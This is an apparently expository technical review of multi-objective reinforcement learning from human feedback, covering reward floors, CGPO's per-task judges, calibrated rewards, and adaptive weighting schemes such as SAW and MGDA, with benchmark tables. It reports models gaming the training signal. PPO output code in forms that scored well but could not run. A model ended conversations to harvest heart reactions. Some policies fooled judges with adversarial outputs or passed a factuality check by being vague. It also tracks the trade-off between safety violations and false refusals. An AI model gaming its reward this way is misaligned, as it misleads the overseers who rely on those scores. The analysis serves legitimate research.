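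| OpenChat-v3.5 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO had the highest helpfulness on four of the five models and the highest or joint-highest harmlessness on four. Standard deviations over five runs were mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so only some of these differences are clear. When Agnihotri and colleagues added humour as a third objective on Zephyr-7B, MOPO beat PARM on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.31) and humour (0.22 to 0.17) but was less harmless (0.17 to 0.23).

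### Choosing floors that make sense

A developer who sets the floors by hand can get them wrong, and the results of Moskovitz and colleagues show that a 10% error can matter. Automatic methods avoid this step, but the developer must still choose an evaluation measure to guide the search that Moskovitz and colleagues used, or the fraction that MOPO uses to reset its floors. People can discuss a floor, unlike a weight, without knowing anything about the training run. A product team can argue about whether 1% or 0.1% of answers may break a rule, but it has no basis for choosing between weights of 0.915 and 1.915.

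When a reward has a floor, no gain on the main objective can make up for falling below it, and improvement beyond the floor adds no value. For example, under a 1% limit, a policy that breaks a rule in 0.9% of its answers counts as no better than one that breaks it in exactly 1%. If the developer values that difference, the objective should include a weighted reward as well as the floor. The general problem that Li, Ju and Shroff study allows both.

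Some sets of floors are impossible to meet. In the example with A and B, the two average rewards always add up to 1, so if a developer sets both floors at 0.6, no policy can meet them and the multipliers rise without limit. The theory rules this out by assuming that some policy scores strictly above every floor, but nobody can check that in advance for a large model. A multiplier that keeps rising during training is therefore a useful warning that the floors may be impossible to meet. Moskovitz and colleagues began their search near the untrained model's scores and gave each pair of targets at most an eighth of the run, because the model otherwise wasted most of its training on targets it could not reach.

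A floor applies only to the measured reward, so a policy can meet it and still cause harms that the reward model overlooks. The multiplier can make this worse because it keeps rising until the score is high enough, even if the policy raises the score by reward hacking. Holding a reward at a target instead of above a floor gives some protection if the developer can find the target with a more trustworthy evaluation. Sampling error is a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. Such guarantees account for limited data, but not for a reward model that measures the wrong thing.

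### A floor on the average and a floor on every response

All these floors apply to averages. In the worked example, the policy meets its floor of 0.3 even though 70% of its responses score 0 on the second reward. If every response had to score at least 0.3, the policy would have to give B every time.

Averaging over prompts can also hide failures. If 5% of prompts are dangerous, a model that complies with all of them can still give harmless answers 95% of the time and so meet a 95% floor.

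A single floor on average harmlessness also has one multiplier, which applies the same weight to every prompt, as fixed weights do. When scores vary enough between prompts, no single weight makes the model both refuse a dangerous request and answer a question about cleaning products. Separate floors for dangerous and ordinary prompts can achieve both, because each floor has its own multiplier, but the developer then has to sort the prompts into the two groups.

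Even a separate floor of 99% allows one dangerous prompt in a hundred to get a harmful answer. Raising it to 100% does not work with a KL penalty, because for any finite multiplier the best policy assigns some probability to every response the reference model might give. Ensuring that every response meets a requirement means checking each one, which is how Xu and colleagues apply their constraints.

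## Separate rewards and judges for each task

Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which Xu and colleagues presented in September 2024, sorts prompts by task, gives each task its own rewards, and checks every response individually. In their experiment, checking answers and running code prevented a collapse in coding that had occurred with a learned reward model, but the balance between tasks still depended on weights that developers choose in advance. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's, which was that CGPO would find the right blend of objectives "in a principled manner", without extensive tuning, and reach a Pareto-optimal point.

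### A separate recipe for each task

CGPO first divides the prompts into non-overlapping tasks. Developers can do this while collecting the prompts or have a language model do it. Each task gets its own reward model and judges. A judge is a rule, test or model that decides whether a response meets a stated requirement. For each task, developers also choose how many responses to generate per prompt, how far the policy may drift from the reference model, and which optimiser turns the scores into updates.

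Xu and colleagues trained on five tasks: general chat, instruction following, maths and coding, engagement, and safety. The first three shared one reward model for helpfulness, because good performance on one tended to come with good performance on the others. For engagement, a second reward model predicted whether users would like a response. For safety, a third scored responses to prompts with harmful intent.

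The judges covered requirements that these reward models assessed poorly. Rules checked more than 30 kinds of exact instruction, such as answering in two paragraphs. Programs compared final maths answers with the known ones and ran unit tests on code. Rules can't determine whether a claim contradicts verified facts, whether a response is unsafe, or whether the policy has refused a harmless request, so language models judged these.

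For maths, coding and instruction following, Xu and colleagues used many responses per prompt and let the model drift a lot, because the judges were precise and the model needed to explore to find correct answers. They used fewer responses and a tighter limit on drift for chat, where the judges were less precise and the model had less need to explore.

This arrangement can handle the two prompts that no single weighting got right when their scores varied enough. A dangerous request goes to the harmful-intent task, where the safety reward model scores it and compliance fails the safety judge. The question about cleaning products goes to general chat, where a refusal fails the false-refusal judge. Neither prompt needs a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the value judgement is now made when prompts are sorted into tasks. If the cleaning question is mistakenly sorted into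 the harmful-intent task, helpfulness doesn't count towards its reward.

Sorting prompts by task doesn't resolve conflicts between objectives on the same prompt either. Whether the mortgage question gets a brief or a thorough answer depends on whatever preference the helpfulness reward model learned from its training data.

### Calibrating the reward

A learned reward model's scores can mean different things on different prompts. It might give every poem about 8 and every maths solution about 2. Unlike GRPO, CGPO's main optimiser compares responses across prompts, so Xu and colleagues first calibrate each score against a baseline response ȳ to the same prompt:

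C(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The baseline can be a good answer from the SFT data, the preferred answer from the reward model's training data, or a response from the reference model. C is the reward model's estimate of the probability that y beats the baseline. It lies between 0 and 1, and a response as good as the baseline scores 0.5.

Calibration puts all the reward models' scores on the same range, but it also implicitly weights them. Near the baseline, a one-point difference in raw score changes C by about 0.24. Between two responses that are both about four points above the baseline, the same difference changes C by only 0.02. So as the policy improves on its baseline, the reward model has less and less influence on which responses training favours. This happens sooner when the baseline is weak.

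CGPO then applies the judges. A response that passes all of them keeps its calibrated reward, and one that fails any of them gets zero. Since C is always above zero, a response that fails a judge scores below any response that passes them all, however high its calibrated reward was. Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward works similarly, but a wrong answer loses only its length reward. CGPO gives no partial credit, so a response that breaks one rule out of five gets the same zero as one that breaks all five.

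### From the reward to an update

Xu and colleagues propose three optimisers. Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG), which did best on maths and coding, multiplies the reward by a further factor that limits drift:

max(0, 1 − log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) / KL_max)

The factor is 1 when the policy and the reference give the response the same probability. It falls as the response becomes more likely under the policy, and reaches zero when the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's reaches KL_max. If the response is less likely under the policy than under the reference, the factor is above 1, which helps bring the probability back up.

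CRPG then subtracts the average reward over the task's batch and updates the parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α · (1/n) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the final reward of response i, R̄ is the average, n is the number of responses and α is the learning rate. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a batch consists of four programs, and the baseline's raw score is 2. The numbers are invented.

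| Program | Raw score | Calibrated | Unit tests | Drift factor | Final reward | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.95 | fail | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
| B | 3 | 0.73 | pass | 1 | 0.73 | +0.39 |
| C | 3 | 0.73 | pass | 0.5 | 0.37 | +0.02 |
| D | 1 | 0.27 | pass | 1 | 0.27 | −0.07 |

A gets by far the highest score from the reward model, but it fails the tests, so CRPG pushes its probability down the most. B and C are equally good, but C is already much more likely than under the reference, so CRPG hardly reinforces it. D works but is a poor answer, and it becomes slightly less likely.

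Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) discards every response that fails a judge or has drifted too far, so the model isn't trained directly on those responses. It picks the remaining response with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it, giving it more weight if its calibrated reward is high. If no responses remain, it uses the baseline response when that passes the judges and skips the prompt otherwise.

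Constrained Online Direct Preference Optimization (CODPO) builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. CODPO forms each pair from the highest-scoring response that passes the judges and the lowest-scoring response that fails, and it skips the prompt if no response passes. An extra term keeps the better response from becoming less likely in absolute terms, which can happen under plain DPO.

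Xu and colleagues designed the three optimisers to work without the Lagrangian method's multipliers, because updating these while training a very large model adds complexity.

### The experiment

Xu and colleagues started from Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.0 70B and gave it two passes of SFT, mostly on open data, followed by a warm-up of 3,000 DPO steps. From the resulting model, they trained with each of the three optimisers for 600 steps, using 1,024 examples per step.

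Xu and colleagues compared the results with two baselines. One continued DPO to 14,000 steps. The other used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL method in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward and the policy learns from the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. The PPO run had the same warm-up, prompts, batch size and number of steps, but it used one reward model, which they trained on all the preference data together, instead of three reward models and a set of judges.

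The table gives the scores out of 100 at the end of training. AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard measure chat, IFEval tests how well the model follows exact instructions, and MBPP and HumanEval test how well it writes short programs, with either zero or four examples in the prompt. The last two rows show failures, so lower is better.

| Measure | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
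| AlpacaEval-2 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| MBPP, no examples | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
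| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| ARC (school science) | 84 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 66 | 63 |
| Engagement | 59 | 71 | 81 | 81 | 72 | 79 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

### What happened to coding under PPO

PPO's coding scores are the most striking. The PPO model solved 0.6% of HumanEval, or one problem out of 164, with no examples in the prompt and 66% with four.

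The model could not have done that if it had forgotten how to program. More likely, PPO had trained it to present its answers in a form that the reward model scored highly but the benchmark could not run, perhaps code wrapped in explanation or a solution described in words. The four examples would then have shown it which form to use. Xu and colleagues call the collapse severe reward hacking, which fits as long as the term isn't taken to mean that the model lost its ability to code.

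The earlier stages of training support this reading. The gap was already large after SFT and before any RL, when the model scored 9% on HumanEval without examples and 62% with them. Between the warm-up and the end of training, CRPG raised the score without examples from 15% to 76%, but the score with examples only from 70% to 71%. On HumanEval, CRPG therefore seems mostly to have taught the model to deliver code that runs, which is very useful to users but is not the same as better programming. On MBPP, the score with examples rose by five points, so the model may also have become somewhat better at programming.

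To test whether the judges made the difference, Xu and colleagues repeated the CRPG run without them. After about 180 steps, its coding scores without examples in the prompt fell much as PPO's had. Maths scores and coding scores with examples still improved, but less than with the judges.

The most informative experiment in the paper is the run without judges, which failed even though it still had separate tasks, separate reward models and calibrated rewards. The unit tests, rather than the sorting of prompts, therefore protected coding, probably because a program in an unusable form fails them however highly the reward model scores it. But Xu and colleagues removed all the judges at once and reported only maths and coding, so the comparison doesn't show whether the judges for factuality, safety and false refusals helped.

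### The claims against the table

Xu and colleagues write that CRPG and CRRAFT significantly outperform PPO and DPO on all benchmarks, but their table contradicts this. CRPG had more safety violations than PPO (5% against 3%) and a slightly lower score on TruthfulQA. CRRAFT scored nine points lower than PPO on engagement and four points lower on MBPP with examples. Several other comparisons are ties. They also write that CODPO matches or beats PPO and DPO on everything except IFEval, but it did worse than both on Arena-Hard as well.

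No single model achieved all the gains over PPO reported in the CGPO abstract. The 12.5-point gain on Arena-Hard comes from CRRAFT, while the gains of 5 points on HumanEval with examples and 2 points each on MATH, GSM8K and ARC come from CRPG. CRRAFT led PPO by only 2 points on HumanEval with examples and tied with it on ARC. The abstract also reports a 7.4% improvement on AlpacaEval-2, which matches neither optimiser's result in the table, where CRPG leads PPO by 1.1 points and CRRAFT leads it by 18.4.

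All six models in the table are Pareto optimal among themselves because none of them dominates another. This includes the PPO model that solved only one HumanEval problem. With fifteen measures, the promised Pareto optimality is easy to achieve, so it is weak evidence of a model's quality.

The trade-off is clearest in safety. CRPG had the fewest false refusals of any model, 4%, and the most safety violations, 5%. CODPO had the fewest violations, 1%, and the most false refusals, 24%. CRRAFT lay between them, with 2% violations and 12% false refusals. All three runs used the same prompts, reward models and judges, so changing the optimiser and its settings moved the model along the front between caution and compliance, much as changing a reward weight would. Xu and colleagues point out that a large enough model could avoid this trade-off, but separate rewards did not avoid it in practice.

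The engagement scores deserve less trust because Xu and colleagues measured engagement with the same predictor that had labelled the reward model's training data. A policy that exploited the predictor's mistakes would therefore look successful. Only Arena-Hard has an error margin, of about two points either way, and differences of one or two points on the other measures may be chance.

The theory also covers less than the abstract implies. Xu and colleagues prove that CRPG approaches the best policy that satisfies the judges, and that the probability of failing a judge shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that some policy can satisfy every judge every time, and that the judges' verdicts are correct. It covers only a single set of prompts, so it doesn't address the balance between tasks.

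### What the comparison with PPO can't separate

The PPO baseline used a single merged reward model with no weights to tune, so it differs from the hand-weighted sum that CGPO was meant to replace. The table doesn't show whether a carefully weighted sum would have done better or worse than this merged model.

PPO also had no access to the correct maths answers or the unit tests, and the CRPG run without judges suggests that this information mattered a great deal. It would have been simple to give PPO a reward of zero for every wrong answer.

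Calibration may explain part of the remaining difference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the same formula on a two-billion-parameter model. After PPO training on the raw reward, the model's length-corrected win rate against its SFT version on AlpacaEval 2.0 was only 0.1%. With the calibrated reward it was 70.8%, and one baseline response per prompt was enough. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic, which fits this explanation.

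In Xu and colleagues' experiment, however, PPO nearly doubled the warm-up model's AlpacaEval-2 score, so its chat performance did not collapse as it did in the smaller experiment. Calibration did not prevent poor coding performance when the judges were missing.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares filtering responses with an extra signal and adding that signal to the reward more directly than CGPO does. It combines a check on the final maths answer with a learned model that scores the steps of the solution. Starting from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO on the final answer alone reached an average accuracy of 37.2%. Adding the step score to the reward lowered this to 35.3%, as the model's output quickly lost its variety. Using the same score only to choose which responses to train on raised accuracy to about 40%. CGPO reverses these roles, using the reliable check to filter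 responses and the learned model to rank them, but in both methods a high learned score can't make up for a wrong answer.

### The weights that remain

Once each task has produced its own update gₗ, CGPO adds them up:

θ ← θ + α · (ρ₁g₁ + ρ₂g₂ + …)

The coefficients ρ are task weights that act like task shares, and developers must set them before training. Xu and colleagues write that optimising each task independently avoids compromises with the others, but all the updates change the same parameters, so tasks may still interfere with each other. Their method removes the weights between rewards within a task but keeps the weights between tasks. They call automatic task weights a promising next step that would further reduce tuning.

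The claim that CGPO needs little tuning is hard to reconcile with its number of settings. With five tasks, a developer has to choose five drift limits, five numbers of responses per prompt, five batch sizes and five task weights, along with the reward models and judges. Some of these are easier to reason about than a reward weight, since a developer can see why maths needs more responses per prompt than chat does, but the developer still has to choose them.

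Task weights still mattered in a later Meta project with several of the same researchers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the framework with CRRAFT to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and added a reward that predicted whether a user would react to a response with a heart. Each reward had its own prompts. They tested the models on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

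| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety also got worse by a similar amount at both non-zero weights. The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, and at the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues dealt with this by trying several weights and preferring the moderate one, which is the procedure CGPO was supposed to make unnecessary. They suggest that future work optimise the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, which would apply CGPO's idea of a constraint to a reward they had simply mixed in.

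Somebody has to notice a fault before they can write a judge for it. A judge for needless goodbyes would be easy to write, but only once somebody had noticed the goodbyes. Judges can also create new ways to score well. CGPO's factuality judge looks for claims that contradict verified facts, so an answer too vague to make any claims would pass. This case fits Li and colleagues' definition of multi-reward hacking, in which the policy that maximises the combined reward is worse by the true standard than some policy with a lower combined reward. The definition places the fault in the combination rather than in any one reward. Multiplying a reward by the judges' verdicts also produces a combined reward, so checking each judge separately is not enough.

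### What later recipes kept and what they replaced

Separate grading for each task is now common. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an RL stage with more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Some tasks are graded by rules, some by a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, and some by a reward model trained on human preferences. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router sends each attempt at a task to rules, to a model that scores it against a rubric, or to both. If a rule-based check crashes, a language model grades the attempt instead.

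CGPO deserves only part of the credit for this. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) traces the use of checkable rewards to DeepSeek-R1 and to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, and uses a separate grader for each of its five training datasets.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) also compares the policy's response with a baseline. Each open-ended prompt has a reference answer, and a model scores the response −1, 0 or 1 for being worse, similar or better. This score is coarser than CGPO's calibrated reward, but because it is capped at 1, the policy can't gain by pushing it ever higher. The developers chose the reference answers by running a tournament among candidates. For prompts with exact instructions, they used both a rule that checks the instruction and a model that assesses quality.

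Learned reward models are now used less. *Mellum2 Technical Report* leaves them out of RL entirely, on the grounds that a program could check the responses to every prompt in the RL data and that noise in a learned reward might have dominated the updates. *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps a learned reward model but uses it only in a separate stage, with a length penalty. It excludes prompts with complex instructions from that stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response had followed them. Xu and colleagues had the same problem and solved it by adding a judge. Using a separate stage, as *Rufus-Air* does, avoids weighing the noisy reward against more precise ones in a single update, though a later stage can still damage what the model learned in an earlier one.

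Some recipes have also dropped the separate settings for each task. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trains on 14 kinds of checkable task in a single GRPO run, with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. It keeps a rule similar to CGPO's that gives zero reward to any response with a malformed layout, whatever else the response gets right. To keep the prompts useful, the developers selected ones the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The run lasted only 20 updates, so it is weak evidence about whether uniform settings hold up in long training.

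*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes a move towards judging with checklists and rubrics written for individual prompts rather than whole tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tests such a system on about 13,000 prompts covering instructions, creative and other writing, and advice on decisions. The best and most stable results on IFEval came from combining a rubric for the prompt, an overall quality score and checks written in code. Removing the code checks made the results worse, even though both model-based scores remained. A rubric can settle a conflict between objectives on the same prompt that a task-level judge leaves open, for instance by requiring a brief answer about mortgages, but whoever writes the rubric then makes that value judgement for each prompt.

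When no program can check the answer, the results depend heavily on how hard the judge is to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against language-model judges, then graded the results with a much stronger model. When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, the policies earned high rewards in training but did badly with the stronger grader. When the judges reasoned first, the policies improved on both measures, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. However, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) notes that these policies did well with the stronger grader partly because they had learned to produce adversarial outputs that fooled it too.

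Meta seems to have kept one of the less prominent findings. When Xu and colleagues started CRPG from the fully trained DPO model instead of the brief warm-up, scores began higher but ended no better, and those for helpfulness, science and maths declined late in training. They suspect that heavy DPO makes a model too rigid to explore. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta reported the same concern about its next generation of models. It used light SFT, dropped more than half of the examples as too easy, and saved a light round of DPO for after RL.

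## Changing the weights during training

Developers who use CGPO or floors still have to choose task weights or minimum levels in advance. Other methods adjust the balance during training. Some change the weight on each reward according to how training is going, while others compute a separate gradient for each objective and look for an update that improves all of them at once. Adjusting weights from simple reward statistics adds almost no computation and has brought small gains. Methods that compute separate gradients can take two to three times as long per step, and experiments so far do not show that they beat carefully tuned fixed weights.

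### A bonus for extending the front

Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B three rewards on maths problems, each 0 or 1, for accuracy, brevity and clarity. (A rule checked clarity by looking for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second".) The simpler of their two methods keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the weighted total by

m = 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the newest version of the model adds to the front formed by earlier versions. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so m is 0.5 when the new version adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a great deal. After every training step, they score the model on validation problems, recalculate m and apply it to all the rewards in the next step.

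The experiments tested this with GRPO and two simpler RL methods, REINFORCE and RLOO. REINFORCE makes each response more likely in proportion to its reward, and RLOO first subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The accuracy-focused setting gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and the other two objectives 0.25 each. The balanced setting weights all three equally, and the efficiency-focused setting gives accuracy 0.25 and the other two 0.375 each. Each figure in the table is an average over the Pareto-optimal versions from one run, so it does not describe a single model.

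| RL method | Weights | Accuracy: fixed | Accuracy: with m | Tokens: fixed | Tokens: with m | Clarity: fixed | Clarity: with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy-focused | 0.832 | 0.850 | 701 | 619 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| GRPO | Balanced | 0.832 | 0.825 | 687 | 683 | 0.935 | 0.955 |
| GRPO | Efficiency-focused | 0.837 | 0.840 | 650 | 731 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| REINFORCE | Accuracy-focused | 0.789 | 0.805 | 837 | 827 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
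| REINFORCE | Balanced | 0.798 | 0.788 | 872 | 837 | 0.994 | 0.978 |
| REINFORCE | Efficiency-focused | 0.778 | 0.790 | 676 | 618 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| RLOO | Accuracy-focused | 0.827 | 0.829 | 677 | 813 | 0.965 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Balanced | 0.820 | 0.823 | 720 | 639 | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| RLOO | Efficiency-focused | 0.830 | 0.843 | 565 | 700 | 0.967 | 0.980 |

The multiplier improved all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. The most impressive result was for accuracy-focused GRPO, where accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and answers became 82 tokens shorter. In the balanced setting, the multiplier slightly reduced GRPO's accuracy.

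The multiplier probably did not cause the GRPO gains. It scales all the rewards together, so it does not change the balance between them. As *SAW* notes, GRPO's normalisation also cancels any constant scaling. If Lu and colleagues used the usual division by the standard deviation, the multiplier could have affected GRPO only slightly, through the KL penalty. The differences in the GRPO rows would then mostly be chance variation between nearly identical runs, and the differences in the other rows are not much larger.

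With REINFORCE and RLOO, the multiplier can change the size of the updates, somewhat as a learning rate does. Lu and colleagues found a higher multiplier in the balanced REINFORCE run than in the other two, and they suspect that overly aggressive updates explain that run's weaker results. REINFORCE results also varied a good deal between identical runs, so they ran each setting three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

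### Weights that follow the gradients

Lu and colleagues' other method does change the balance, and it needs no preferences from the developer. It starts with equal weights and, at each step, updates them by

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(η · Iᵢ / μ), where Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

and then rescales them to add up to 1. Here gᵢ is the gradient of the average reward on objective i, η is the learning rate, and a larger μ makes the weights change more slowly.

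The rule comes from asking which weights would raise the unweighted sum of all the objectives fastest. A small step d changes objective i by about gᵢ · d. If d is η times the weighted sum of the gradients, the total change across all objectives is about η · (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …). Weight should therefore move towards objectives with a large I, and the exponential keeps the new weights close to the old ones. An objective has a large I if its gradient is long or points the same way as the others.

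Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients of its two objectives are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1). They conflict, because g₁ · g₂ = −3. Their sum is (−2, 1), so I₁ = −2 and I₂ = 7. With η/μ = 0.1, one update moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.29 and 0.71. Equal weights already made the first objective worse, and the new weights make it worse still. The rule produces this result because the second objective gains more than the first loses. The rule also still depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling a reward doubles its gradient and quadruples that gradient's contribution to that objective's I.

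In the maths runs, the weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which makes sense because the model had learned to be brief early on. With GRPO, this method matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights and produced much shorter answers. With REINFORCE, its accuracy was 0.802, compared with 0.764 for the best fixed weights. With RLOO, its accuracy was 0.820, compared with 0.830 for the efficiency-focused weights, but its answers averaged 701 tokens instead of 824.

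However, fixed weights did about as well in Lu and colleagues' hypervolume experiment as the gradient-based method did in a separate experiment. Efficiency-focused GRPO with fixed weights reached an accuracy of 0.837, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, while the gradient-based method reached 0.836, 650 and 0.980. The two experiments used different learning-rate schedules, and the gradient-based one almost switched off clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. In the gradient-based experiment, the same fixed weights produced answers of 842 tokens. The gradient-based method therefore made up for settings that suited fixed weights badly, but it did not clearly beat fixed weights under better settings.

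### Weights that follow the spread of rewards

*SAW* (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), from June 2026, uses a much cheaper signal. For each reward, it divides the standard deviation over the whole batch by the average, which gives the coefficient of variation. It then sets each weight to that reward's share of the total:

w_k = CV_k / (CV₁ + CV₂ + …), where CV_k = σ_k / μ_k

For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It is 3 when the model earns the reward 10% of the time, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. If the model earns one reward 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, their weights are therefore 0.25 and 0.75. As the model improves on one objective, that objective's weight shrinks and the weights of the others grow. Developers who care more about one objective can multiply its weight by a fixed priority.

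Adding the same amount to every score changes the coefficient of variation, although doubling every score does not. Scores with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of 0.125, and adding 8 to each score halves it. *SAW* shifts each reward so that its lowest possible value is about zero. A learned reward model has no known lowest value, so the weights would depend on an arbitrary choice of how far to shift its scores.

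The experiments covered tool calling, with rewards for correctness and format, and summarising Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and brevity. In tool calling, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while format was still improving, though one might expect format to level off first. The table compares equal fixed weights with Lu and colleagues' gradient-based method and *SAW*. Tool-calling scores are percentages, and summary scores are out of 20.

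| Task and model | RL method | Equal weights | Gradient-based | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |
| Summaries, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
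| Summaries, 1.5 billion | GDPO | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

*SAW* scored highest in all six comparisons, but its lead over equal weights on tool calling ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 points. Each score is an average over four rounds of testing, so it does not show how much results would vary if the models were trained again. In the GD²PO experiments, tool-calling gains of one or two points were often smaller than the variation between training runs. *SAW*'s lead across all six comparisons is more persuasive than its lead in any one. All six used two rewards and compared the adaptive methods only with equal weights.

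### An update that improves both objectives

None of these methods prevents an update from harming an objective. With the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 1), plain averaging gives the update (−1, 0.5). This lowers the first objective by 1 and raises the second by 3.5, in units of the step size. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2009, searches for an update that improves both.

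MGDA takes the shortest vector that can be made by mixing the gradients with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. If the first gradient has coefficient c, the mixture is

d = c · (1, 0) + (1 − c) · (−3, 1) = (4c − 3, 1 − c)

and its squared length is (4c − 3)² + (1 − c)². Setting the derivative, 34c − 26, to zero gives c = 13/17. The update is then 13/17 of the first gradient plus 4/17 of the second, or (1/17, 4/17). It changes the first objective by 1/17 and the second by −3/17 + 4/17, which is also 1/17.

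As c varies, the mixture moves along the straight line between the two gradients. At the point on that line closest to zero, d is at right angles to the line, so (g₁ − g₂) · d = 0, which is why both objectives gain the same amount. If the closest point is one of the gradients itself, the other objective gains at least as much as the one with that gradient. The same idea works with more objectives, and the resulting direction makes the smallest gain as large as possible for a step of a given length.

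Protecting the first objective reduces the sum of the two gains to about 0.12, compared with 2.5 for plain averaging. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the first reward is multiplied by 2, its gradient becomes (2, 0) and the coefficients change to 8/13 and 5/13. The first objective then gains only half as much as the second, measured in the original units.

Gradient surgery, which Cai and colleagues applied within each module, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. It turns the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 1) into (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 1), whose average improves the first objective by 0.05 and the second by 0.5. When the gradients are at right angles, there is nothing to remove, so surgery is the same as plain averaging. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found nearly this case in a model that both interprets and generates images. The two tasks'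 gradients were almost at right angles but very different in length, so the longer one still largely determined the update after surgery.

### Stopping is not choosing

MGDA stops when some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. At such a point, called Pareto stationary, no small step improves every objective, at least to a first-order approximation. Reaching one is little evidence that the trade-off between objectives is good.

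In the earlier example, a policy gives either A = (1, 0) or B = (0, 1). Making A more likely raises the first average reward by as much as it lowers the second, so the two gradients are opposites at every mix and averaging them gives zero. MGDA therefore leaves the model at its starting mix, whether it gives A 90% of the time or 50%. Every mix is Pareto optimal, and MGDA has no criterion for choosing among them. With a weight or a floor, the developer could at least specify a preference.

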